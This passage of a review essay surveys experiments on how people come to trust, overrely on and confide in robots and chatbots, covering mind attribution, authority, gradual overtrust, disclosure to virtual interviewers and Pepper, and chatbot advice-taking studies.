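Students who had searched with an incompetent but attentive dog copied its wrong answers about as often as those who had searched with a competent one. Those whose dog had been both incompetent and aloof copied fewer. The difference in copying between the two groups with incompetent dogs only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), but the difference in stated trust was much clearer. In interviews, 68% of the students with the incompetent, attentive dog said they trusted its judgement. One said it "made me feel that I could count on it", and others excused its errors because they made mistakes themselves.

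The dog stayed friendly while it made mistakes, whereas Pepper's mistakes were themselves unfriendly. An owner might therefore keep trusting a considerate robot that is often wrong about her tablets, but quickly lose patience with one that talks over her. Other differences between the studies could matter just as much. Pepper behaved well at first and then badly, while the incompetent dog did badly from the start. Pepper's arguments were also plainly illogical, while the students got no feedback on the puzzles and often could not have known that the dog was wrong. If people judge an adviser by its manner because they are uncertain, the errors that matter most at home are the ones an owner can't easily notice, such as the robot recording that she took a pill when she didn't. An experiment could separate these explanations by having an expressive robot and a motionless one each make factual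 errors with some people and social errors with others.

Manor and colleagues measured how warm and competent the dog seemed, but not how much mind people saw in it. Some students said it had "sensed" them or "cared", which could be mind attribution or just a manner of speaking. A dog also isn't humanlike, although most people believe dogs can feel. The experiment shows that attentive behaviour can increase reliance on wrong answers without a human shape, but not whether it does so by making people see a mind.

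### Other reasons for complying

Salem and colleagues asked their participants to explain what they had done in the friend's house. Twenty-six of the 40 gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning they had simply followed instructions. Six expressed regret. Eight referred to the experimental setting or said they would not normally have acted as they did. The researchers suspect the true number in this last group was higher, because they never asked about it directly.

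Participants in an experiment may obey a robot because they feel safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists this among the explanations that Robinette and colleagues considered for the evacuation results. The volunteers might have known that a university would not let them get hurt, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Earlier simulations without a realistic emergency are some evidence against the safety explanation, because people in them were in even less danger but did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

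People may also follow a wrong robot because they see it as an **authority**. Robinette's team suggested that their robot became an authority figure under time pressure. A few of Salem's participants mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed an experimenter's orders to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* tested obedience to robots more directly. Participants did a visual search task, and whenever they asked to stop, a coach urged them to go on practising. The coach was a person, a small NAO humanoid or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner. A further study added a Baxter robot and recruited people from a culture with a strict chain of command. Participants obeyed a robot for up to 11 minutes, though they obeyed the person more. The robots' human-likeness had only weak effects on obedience.

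A robot's authority may come entirely from the people behind it. Some of Salem's participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. One expected it to be right because someone had programmed it "appropriately and accordingly to do the right thing". Trusting those people requires no belief about the robot's mind. A buyer of a home robot could trust the manufacturer in the same way.

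People may also follow a robot to be polite. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which players picked bricks of different values. In one arrangement, a player could see a brick of the highest possible value, while the robot pointed to another that the player couldn't see. In about 30% of cases, players gave up the certain best choice and took the hidden brick. This was the first move of a game, and the experimenter had said that the robot was running a new program, so it had no track record to justify their choice. The researchers suggest that players either overtrusted the humanoid or were being kind to it. Kindness would fit Nass and Moon's view that people apply social rules to machines out of habit. The hidden brick turned out to be worth just as much, so players lost nothing by following the robot.

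Novelty alone can lead people to go along with a robot. ISPR's *Study* covers an experiment in which a researcher named Booth sent a robot to get into a student dormitory. Only one person asked whether it had permission to enter, and another admitted letting it in for a Snapchat video. Several of Salem's participants likewise said they were so absorbed in the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked.

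These explanations lead to different predictions for homes. If people comply mainly because the robot is new, because they want to please the experimenter, or because they assume the university will keep them safe, laboratory results would exaggerate the risk at home. Novelty should wear off within weeks, and an owner alone with a robot has no experimenter or university. Politeness and faith in the manufacturer could last much longer, as could trust based on the robot having been right every time so far, which short experiments hardly capture.

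### How overtrust builds up

Ullrich and colleagues studied this last process with 110 people, mostly students. Participants imagined being on a 28-day safari, having left their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between a day trip, with jungle pictures and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help if needed. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed three days in a row in the fourth.

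| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (with failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose fastest in the first week, and people checked less and less until the robot failed, which is the ongoing kind of overreliance. By the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats (58%) had died. Checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, would have saved any of them. People averaged fewer checks than this even in the first week, and by the third they made only about two-thirds as many as needed.

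Warnings did little to prevent overreliance. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot botching a meal, and their initial trust averaged 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed. After the robot performed well for a week, the averages rose to 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the video nor bad customer reviews significantly changed the number of checks or the number of cats that died.

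People can reasonably trust a robot more as its record improves, but a few weeks of good performance prove less than they may think. If, once a month on average, a robot records a tablet as taken when it wasn't, it has about an even chance of getting through its first three weeks without making that error. An owner who stops checking then knows that the robot doesn't fail every other day, but doesn't yet know whether it is safe to rely on.

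The cat experiment did not measure mind attribution. The robot's repeated success and the tedium of checking are enough to explain the results without it. However, the participants were choosing for an imaginary cat, and skipping the check was more fun for them than leaving the pill box shut is for the woman.

Errors may matter more if they happen early. In the 154-person storyboard experiment in *A matter of consequences*, a robot's errors affected trust most when they were serious and came at the start. *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, examined the same question over three weeks with six people, who each visited the Hertfordshire house six times. The robot, a Care-O-bot 4 with a head and two arms, played games, served drinks and booked restaurants. On either the first or the last day, it also gave a visitor the participant's personal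 information and appeared to have left the gas on.

At the end, the robot announced a fire in the garage. Two of the three people who had seen the errors on the last day were willing to let the robot handle the fire alone, and the third wanted to tackle it with the robot. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day trusted it to handle the fire. Five days of good service apparently affected trust more than learning that same day that the robot had forgotten the gas. Three people per group are far too few to establish this, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which runs of errors near the end of an interaction had a particular effect on trust.

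### Evidence from real homes

No field study in people's own homes appears to have measured both mind attribution and reliance on a robot's wrong advice. The study by Rossi and colleagues came closest to domestic life, but its participants went home after each session. Its questionnaires covered the robot's reliability and people's attitudes to robots, but not whether participants attributed agency or experience to the robot.

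Ethics is part of the reason. Salem and colleagues point out that a review board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger, and that researchers can't observe people who don't know they are taking part. A researcher can't have a robot give a 78-year-old false information about her blood-pressure tablets. Researchers could use harmless errors, such as the wrong bin day or opening time, if the owners had agreed in advance that the robot would sometimes make them.

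Studies can also measure perceived mind alongside errors. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* examines whether a robot can regain trust more easily from people who attribute intentions to it. In a virtual warehouse, a robot picked ten boxes, and participants approved or rejected each one by its serial number. A home study could similarly ask owners to rate the robot's mind before the first planted error, then record which errors they acted on.

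## What people disclose to humanlike robots

The third link in the supposed chain is that trust leads to self-disclosure. Two mechanisms could lead people to tell a machine personal things, but they work in opposite directions.

People may confide in a robot because they feel rapport with it or because they don't expect it to judge them, and these explanations predict opposite effects of seeing a mind in the robot. People open up to a listener who nods, remembers what they said and offers something personal in return, and they may do the same with a robot that behaves this way. If so, seeing a mind in the robot should increase disclosure. But people also hide things because they fear what a listener will think of them, so they should find it easier to talk to a machine they believe can't judge them. In that case, seeing a mind in the robot should reduce disclosure.

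### Nobody there to judge

The best-known evidence on freedom from judgement is an experiment that Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published in 2014. *It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper from the same year by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. They recruited 239 adults for a spoken health-screening interview with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended on something positive. The character nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy.

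An experimenter told some participants that software ran the character, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was working it like a puppet. Either software or a hidden operator actually controlled the character, regardless of what participants had been told.

In the study by Lucas and colleagues, participants who believed that software was in control reported less fear that the interviewer would think badly of them (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and did less to present themselves in a good light (56.3, against 59.8). Who actually controlled the interviewer made no detectable difference to either score. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, participants who believed software was in control showed more sadness on their faces, and observers rated them as more open. They were also more honest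 about their symptoms, including embarrassing ones, according to USC Today.

The effect on fear is probably smaller than the standardised difference of 0.75 reported in the companion paper, because the paper's own averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. Gratch and colleagues also excluded more than a third of the participants, including those who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. These exclusions may have left groups that were not fully comparable, since people who doubt that software can hold a conversation may differ from people who doubt that a stranger is watching.

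All the participants saw the same face, so the experiment cannot show whether a faceless machine would have made them more or less open. It also did not measure how much of a mind they attributed to the character. Someone could have thought the software was attentive and intelligent without thinking it could feel contempt. Gratch and colleagues designed the character to build rapport without a human there to judge. A home robot may offer the same combination, since it can be friendly and, as far as its owner knows, nobody is operating it.

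Fear of judgement should matter most when people have something to hide. Gratch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people disclosed more on computerised questionnaires than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. *Better Data from AI Users* summarises a 2016 study in which people preferred an on-screen interviewer for more sensitive topics and a human one for less sensitive topics. Some people also care more than others about the listener's opinion. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (Kang, 2010) concluded that virtual humans can get socially anxious people to disclose more than real interviewers can.

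### A person, a robot and a voice assistant

If rapport with a humanlike machine makes people disclose more, they should tell a humanoid robot more than they tell a loudspeaker. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments at the University of Glasgow that tested this. Each participant answered questions about subjects such as money, work, family and health from a person, from the small humanoid NAO and from a Google Nest Mini, a voice assistant with no face or limbs. The person was one of the researchers, who also secretly controlled both machines, and all three used the same script. The researchers counted the words in each recording and asked participants to rate how much they thought they had disclosed, from 1 to 7.

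| Experiment | Measure | Person | NAO | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (26 people) | Words spoken | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| | Disclosure as participants judged it | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| 2 (27 people) | Words spoken | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| | Disclosure as participants judged it | 4.12 | 3.87 | 2.97 |
| 3 (61 people) | Words spoken | 127 | 86 | 85 |
| | Disclosure as participants judged it | 3.63 | 3.26 | 2.98 |

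People said the most to the person, although the difference in word count was not significant in the first experiment. They said about as much to the robot as to the voice assistant, yet they attributed more experience to the robot in all three experiments and more agency to it in the second and third. This is direct evidence against a strong link between mind attribution and how much people say. A weaker link remains possible, since even the largest experiment could not rule out a difference of about 20 words in either direction.

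Participants' sense of how much they had disclosed did not always match what they had said. In the second experiment, they believed they had told the robot nearly as much as the person and considerably more than the voice assistant, but they had used about half as many words with the robot as with the person, and the same number as with the voice assistant. Participants in that experiment rated all three conversations at the end of the session, while those in the third rated each conversation straight afterwards. The gap in perceived disclosure between the robot and the voice assistant was 0.90 points in the second experiment and 0.27 in the third, where it was not significant. Laban and colleagues suggest that people who look back on a conversation judge what they said partly by how the listener seemed to them. If so, owners could underestimate how much they have told a smart speaker, because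 it never seemed like someone they were confiding in.

The preference for the person is compatible with Lucas and colleagues' finding because the topics here were less sensitive. Most people don't need to hide their hobbies, so talking to a machine gave them little protection. A word count also measures how much people disclose, not how sensitive it is. "I've stopped taking my tablets" is only five words long, but an owner might say it to a robot and not to her doctor.

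Some of the reasons for caution at home were also absent in the laboratory. The researchers told participants that they would not actively listen to the conversations with the machines, that the voice assistant's software had no connection to Google and that its Wi-Fi was off. Owners of a commercial robot would usually not get these assurances.

Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, reanalysed these recordings to see whether people talked about different things with each of the three listeners. They used software to sort the answers into themes, such as family relationships or physical fitness, and found no significant difference in how often each theme came up across listeners. This is weak evidence that people choose the same subjects whoever is listening, because each listener asked set questions, which the researchers had allocated at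 random, and people mostly talk about what they are asked.

### When the machine talks about itself

When one person confides in another, the other usually confides something in return. Robots and chatbots can imitate this by claiming to have had experiences of their own. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) tested how such claims combine with a humanlike appearance. They had 193 Korean students chat briefly by text with Cure, a scripted counsellor presented as an AI. Its picture showed either a woman or a faceless robotic device.

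Cure discussed academic stress, relationships and time management in one of three ways. In the first version, it gave only facts. In another, it recounted a painful experience that somebody else had described to it. In the version with the deepest disclosure, it presented the painful experience and the feelings as its own. Students then rated their intimacy with Cure from 1 to 7, with these adjusted averages:

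| Cure's picture | Facts only | Somebody else's experience | Its own experience and feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Intimacy was highest when Cure told someone else's story if the picture showed a device, and when Cure claimed the feelings as its own if the picture showed a woman. Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern. With the picture of a woman, average trust rose from 3.19 when Cure gave only facts to 4.26 when it claimed the feelings as its own. With the picture of a device, the averages were 4.12 for facts only, 4.37 for someone else's story and 3.60 for Cure's own feelings, and no two of them differed significantly.

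What Cure said about itself had a clear overall effect on intimacy, while its picture did not. Neither had a significant overall effect on trust, but appearance and conversation interacted for both outcomes. A confession made Cure seem closer and more competent when it was pictured as a woman, but not when it was pictured as a device. Jang and colleagues' explanation is that a strong claim to feelings is jarring when it comes from something that looks like a machine, which is similar to Schein and Gray's explanation of the uncanny valley.

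The peak for the device warrants caution. The researchers removed 21 of the 52 people in that group because their responses had arrived in an unusual burst and they differed from the rest of the sample. They had reason to do this, but the rise and fall depends on that group, and they had not registered their analysis in advance. The versions also differed in more than depth. A counsellor that retells what someone else has confided might make a user wonder whether it will repeat her own story. The trust questions would not have detected this concern, because they covered Cure's competence as a counsellor but not its discretion.

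Students replied by choosing from prewritten answers, so the experiment could not measure what they would have disclosed. *Getting acquainted*, a study of children, did measure disclosure. A robot asked children for their favourite pets, sports and colours, then talked about its own. One version always said it shared the child's favourite, while the other was less explicit and sometimes preferred something else. Children disclosed significantly more to the robot that always agreed, with a median score of 13 against 10. The robot had no favourites, so the agreement that led children to say more was a scripted falsehood.

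Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy*, also found that conversation had more effect than appearance. Their 918 online participants felt more empathy for an agent that disclosed something relevant to the situation, which was a conversation about work. Whether the agent looked like a human or a robot had no overall effect. However, feeling empathy for a machine is not the same as confiding in it, and both studies varied appearance only on a screen. They don't show how people respond when a humanoid robot in their home talks about its feelings.

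### Five weeks of conversations

A robot at home would have far longer to build rapport. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), 39 people had ten video calls with the humanoid Pepper over five weeks. In each call, Pepper asked three questions about everyday matters such as work, money or mental health, and replied sympathetically. People's answers grew by about five words per session.

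In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with 34 people caring for a relative or friend. On the fitted trend, the carers' answers grew from about 52 words in the first session to 111 in the tenth. Their own ratings of how much they disclosed rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the carers may not have fully noticed how much more they were saying.

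The carers also came to see more mind in Pepper, with its agency rating rising from about 60 to 69 out of 100 and its experience rating from 55 to 70. This fits the idea that mind attribution and disclosure grow together, but it does not show whether either causes the other. Talking at length about one's life could make the listener seem more understanding. Both could also have risen because the carers got used to the calls. The study had no comparison group that talked to a person or a voice assistant for five weeks.

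Longer answers may not be more candid. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who used a virtual human slanted their answers more over time to make a good impression, while people who used a text system slanted theirs less. As a machine becomes more like an acquaintance, its users may start to care what it thinks of them and feel less free from judgement.

Disclosure does not always grow over time. The 2023 study cites research in which people had seven conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They found it predictable after the first conversation and felt less friendship towards it as the weeks passed. Pepper raised a new subject in each conversation, which may have delayed boredom.

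The carers seem to have benefited from talking. Their mood improved after the calls, and over the five weeks they reported less loneliness, accepted their role more and blamed others less. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the robot. Still, disclosure to a machine is not harmful in itself, and a carer with nobody else to talk to might reasonably want more of it.

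Neither study set out to measure dependence, and neither could easily have detected it. Pepper called twice a week at agreed times, so participants could not turn to it whenever they wanted or cancel plans with friends to talk to it. A study of dependence would need to let people choose how often they talked to the robot, record whether they saw less of other people, and measure how they coped when the robot was taken away. Chiang and colleagues cite evidence that people who feel lonely, stressed or low tend to disclose more to robots, so the people most at risk may also be the ones who talk most. Laban (2025) suggests in *What People Share With a Robot When Feeling Lonely and Stressed* that robots with language models may affect users' well-being more because they can hold richer conversations. They could also ask about what users had just disclosed, which Pepper's script did not allow.

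### Who receives the information

Overreliance does harm when a machine is wrong, but disclosure can do harm even when the machine works perfectly, because the harm depends on who receives the information and what they do with it. Suppose the woman with the pill box tells the robot that her memory is getting worse, and it understands every word. She benefits if the robot uses this only to remind her about her tablets, but if the recording also reaches a company employee, a hacker or an insurer, she may be harmed without ever learning why.

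She also has less chance to correct a mistake when she confides in the robot. If it is wrong about a tablet, she can check the pill box, and after a few errors she can stop relying on it. If it leaks something she told it, she sees no sign of the leak at home, and she cannot take back what she has already said.

The experiment by Gratch and colleagues shows that users can easily be wrong about who is listening. Some participants believed they were talking to software while a person was choosing its replies, and the person's involvement did not make them more guarded. Their openness depended on who they believed was listening. Gratch and colleagues also quote an explanation that people are frank with computers partly because of "an illusion of privacy" and the impression that their answers disappear into the machine. That impression could be badly mistaken with a home robot that stores conversations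 and sometimes has a remote operator.

People's privacy concerns are not a reliable guide to how much they reveal, either. Laban and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a study in which participants knew that other people were operating the robot. More participants reported privacy concerns when the operators could only hear them than when the operators could also see them, even though being seen as well as heard gave away more information.

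The problem is harder when the robot asks questions. Participants in the Glasgow experiments answered a robot's questions about their finances and mental health minutes after meeting it. They knew they were in a study, and the questions were mild, so this is not evidence that they would have told it their bank details. Holbrook and colleagues found that people said they were more willing to entrust passwords to humanoids, but the question was hypothetical. At home, many of a robot's requests for personal information would be legitimate. A robot that manages medication needs a record of what its owner takes, and the owner may find it hard to tell which of its questions are necessary.

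A home robot will collect much of its information without anyone disclosing it. Its cameras can record an unopened letter from a hospital or an argument in the hall. People who see a mind in the robot may expose less to its cameras, even if they tell it more. For example, someone might undress in front of a robot she regards as an appliance, but close the bathroom door if she sees a mind in it, as she would with a guest.

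Reminding owners that the robot is only a machine might make them more careful about its advice, but it could also make them less careful about what they say to it, because a machine cannot think badly of them. Owners also need to know who can hear or see them, what the company keeps and for how long. A light can show when an operator is connected, but not whether somebody will listen to the recording later.

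## Mind attribution and reliance on chatbots

Few of the robot experiments measured both how much mind people saw in a machine and whether they followed its advice, but two large chatbot studies did. Chatbots are also a useful comparison because they have no body that could impress or unsettle people. If seeing a mind in a machine is enough to make people follow its advice, the effect should still appear when the machine communicates through text alone.

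### Advice under ChatGPT's name

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) carried out the most direct test in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In July and August 2024, they recruited US adults in proportion to the census by age and gender, and kept 410 after exclusions. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the participant saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could switch.

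The researchers took the advice from ten people who had done the task earlier, not from ChatGPT. This let them control how accurate the advice was. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own.

Before or after this task, participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten of the states, such as memory and planning, concerned intelligence, which is close to what other studies call agency. The other ten, such as fear and pleasure, concerned experience. Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

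Participants rated intelligence at 59 on average and experience at only 12, much the same pattern as with the robot Kismet. The average rating for consciousness was 22, but half the participants gave 6 or less, and 43% gave the lowest possible rating.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for every 10 points of perceived intelligence. Those who credited it with more experience switched somewhat less often, after controlling for perceived intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI with emotions to be volatile or biased, and so a poor source of facts, but their data cannot show whether this is the reason.

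Participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more often. The correlation between consciousness ratings and switching was −0.10, and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive link. People who said they trusted the advice on this task did switch more (0.58), but they answered that question at the end, when they already knew how often they had switched.

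The findings about the robot Ray help explain the results for consciousness. Whether people said that Ray had a mind depended mostly on whether they thought it could feel. Consciousness ratings of ChatGPT also depended more on experience than on intelligence. Experience and intelligence were linked to advice-taking in opposite directions, so the two links may have cancelled out. Asking people only whether they think a chatbot is conscious would therefore reveal almost nothing about who follows its advice.

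Participants' use of other AI products also suggests that people who think ChatGPT is more conscious don't necessarily take more of its advice. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious than other participants did, but took less of its advice. Frequent users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa took more of its advice, but did not differ from other participants in how conscious they thought it was. Perhaps people who often ask a voice assistant for facts get used to accepting the answer.

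### How much of this was overreliance?

Switching hardly changed participants' accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%. The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often people followed right and wrong advice. Each question had only two possible answers, so advice that contradicted a participant was right whenever the participant was wrong. For an average participant with 40 questions, the figures come to about this:

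| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Times it contradicted the participant | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Times the participant switched | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Share followed | 60% | 57% |

Participants could barely tell good advice from bad. Nearly half of their switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The participants' behaviour was mostly sensible. They could expect the real ChatGPT to know that Germany has more people than Colombia, so deferring to it on such questions was a good policy. The researchers had replaced it with a much worse adviser and given participants no feedback that would have revealed the change. Switching also didn't reduce participants' accuracy on average, because the advice was as accurate as their own first answers.

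This is therefore good evidence about reliance, but only indirect evidence about overreliance. Colombatto and colleagues related mind ratings to how often people switched, without separating right advice from wrong. People who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT probably followed more of both, since participants in general hardly distinguished between them. An experiment could show that seeing intelligence leads people into mistakes only if the advice was worse than their own judgement, or if they had some chance of noticing its errors. The woman with the pill box could notice an error by looking in the box.

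Perceived competence could also explain the link with intelligence. The ratings included "knowing" and "memory", and the experiment did not measure perceived competence separately, so it cannot show that seeing a mind in a chatbot has any effect beyond that of perceived competence.

### Feelings, facts and personal advice

Country populations are an unusual subject for advice because knowing them doesn't require feelings. Colombatto and colleagues point out that emotions may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health. Someone wondering whether to call an estranged brother may want advice from a person who knows what a family quarrel feels like. Believing that a chatbot can feel could give her a reason to listen to it, and the negative link with experience could disappear or reverse.

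Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared factual with personal topics in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, but they measured only ratings. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 short exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0 on one assigned subject: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

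For about half the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the others, the instructions varied two kinds of empathy, namely understanding what the user feels (cognitive) and sharing the feeling (affective). Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two exchanges. The move from the minimal to the maximal setting had these effects:

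| What the instructions changed | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

The chatbot's warmth made it seem human, but people trusted it because of its competence. Christoforakos and colleagues similarly found that the robot Pepper's performance affected trust far more than its name, voice and gestures did. Competence seems to matter more for trust than seeming human does, whether or not the assistant has a body.

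Most of the gain in trust came from moving from the lowest setting to the medium one. A chatbot of medium competence scored 1.97 points higher on trust than a minimally competent one, and maximal competence added only 0.34 more. Raising warmth above medium had no detectable effect on trust. Commercial assistants are usually polite and fairly capable, so differences between them may affect trust much less than the table suggests.

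Competence may also partly explain the result for cognitive empathy. The instructions to show more cognitive empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points, but ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may have trusted the more understanding chatbot because it gave better answers.

Participants who discussed personal subjects found the chatbot more humanlike than those who discussed biology or history. In the warmth and competence group, the averages were 4.09 and 3.32. Participants who discussed personal subjects also felt closer to the chatbot (2.51, against 1.68). Kadambi and colleagues describe personal topics as amplifying the effects of the chatbot's manner, but this comparison shows only that some ratings were higher for personal topics, whatever the manner. Trust and usefulness did not differ significantly between topics.

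This neither supports nor rules out the idea that people trust a chatbot more on emotional matters because it seems more human when discussing them. Only about 29 people in each half of the experiment discussed each kind of topic, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference in trust. The researchers also did not record whether anyone acted on the chatbot's relationship advice, which people might do because they felt close to it, regardless of how much trust they reported.

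### Companions, tools and machines

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to a causal test of mind attribution by changing what people heard about chatbots without changing the chatbots themselves.

In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of three videos made for the study, or no video, then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities. Each video was under five minutes long. One explained how language models produce text and presented them as machines. Another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

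The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. Ratings of emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15, still very low. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so participants were not just repeating the script.

This group reported less trust in language models' answers (4.31 out of 7) than the group that had watched the tool video (4.77). If mind attribution raised trust, this group should have reported the most. The videos differed in other ways, and the tool video's list of tasks that models do well is itself a reason to trust them. Still, a short video can make people attribute more mind to a chatbot without making them trust its answers more.

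In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people who used chatbots at most twice a week, and this time also measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Half of the replies were wrong and, independently of this, half were self-contradictory. In one, Theta said that food takes about 30 seconds to reach the stomach, then that most studies put it at 7 seconds.

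The companion video again raised mind attribution, but it did not significantly change how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Agreed with Theta |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

The experiment could not have detected an effect of mind attribution on reliance as small as the one its own data suggest. In an exploratory analysis, participants who gave higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, and each extra point multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.18. If this link is entirely causal, and the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point, as it did in the first study, agreement would rise from 75.8% to about 77.3%. The margin of error for each group was around 5 percentage points. The result rules out a large effect of the video, but a small effect through perceived intelligence is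 still possible.

Emotional ratings predicted neither more nor less agreement. This study and the one with country populations therefore both link reliance to perceived intelligence, and neither finds that people follow a chatbot more because they think it can feel.

Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers, but some of this agreement may not have been overreliance. They never gave an answer before seeing Theta's, and intuition often misleads on these questions, so many people might have made the same mistakes without help. Participants agreed with fewer of Theta's right answers (71%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

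The machine video did affect reliance, and this is the more useful result for anyone designing a warning. Participants who had watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% among all participants. They accepted consistent replies at least as often as the others did, so they had not become more suspicious of everything. In the first study, the machine video had not lowered mind ratings, so it probably worked in some other way, perhaps by reminding people that such systems can produce fluent nonsense. The extra caution did not help participants find right answers, because the researchers had made half of the contradictory replies correct. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is usually a better sign of an error.

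For a home robot, this suggests that explaining how the software goes wrong could reduce overreliance even if the owner still sees a mind in the robot. But the owner would have to be able to notice the error, which may be hard when the robot calmly and wrongly reports that a pill was taken, because the report doesn't contradict itself.

### Human-likeness and financial risk

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied whether investment recommendations seem safer when they come from a humanlike chatbot. Their 1,256 participants, mostly Americans, consulted a simulated chatbot about investing their savings. The chatbot had a man's photograph or a picture of a computer, was called David or a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or mechanical style. The researchers assigned the eight combinations at random.

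The writing style raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed the most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing. None of the three significantly affected trust in the chatbot's competence (cognitive trust) or in its goodwill (affective trust).

Yet participants who *perceived* the chatbot as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues argue that the design works through perception, and that people respond differently to the same photograph or tone. This is possible, since even the most humanlike design scored only 0.57 points above the fully mechanical one on human-likeness. If each point of human-likeness raised cognitive trust by the estimated 0.218 points, the two designs would differ in trust by only 0.12 points, which a comparison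 of groups of about 157 people would usually miss. But, as with the robot Ray, the correlation could equally arise because people with a good general impression of the adviser rated it higher on both measures. The study randomized only the design, which did not detectably change trust.

Overall, participants who found the chatbot more human thought the recommended investment slightly riskier, with a correlation of 0.10. But human-likeness was also indirectly linked to lower perceived risk through cognitive trust, since people with more cognitive trust saw less risk. The link was stronger among those who said they knew little about finance. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable, the direct link between human-likeness and perceived risk was clearly positive, perhaps because a friendly manner looks to them like a sales technique.

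This experiment supports the concern that inexperienced users may be more inclined to treat a humanlike manner as a sign of competence. It does not show that they would lose money as a result, because nobody in it invested any money or had to decide whether to take the advice.

The finding that design had no effect on trust fits the mixed results in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*. In one experiment it covers, people trusted a humanlike chatbot more if it was warm than if it was competent, but trusted a machinelike one more if it was competent. Experiments with chatbots in ten countries also found no average effect of humanlike design on trust. However, the average can be zero even if humanlike design raises trust in some cases and lowers it in others, and a company would choose the manner that suited its product.

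The same review shows that little of this research examines behaviour. It covers 33 studies of trust in AI published between January 2023 and June 2025, and 24 of them relied on questionnaires alone. An earlier review of research from 2011 to 2021 found almost the same proportion.

### Autonomy and sentience

Even if intelligence is the part of mind that goes with reliance, giving a machine more agency may not make people rely on it more. Agency can mean having goals of one's own as well as reasoning well, and people may not want an assistant with its own goals.

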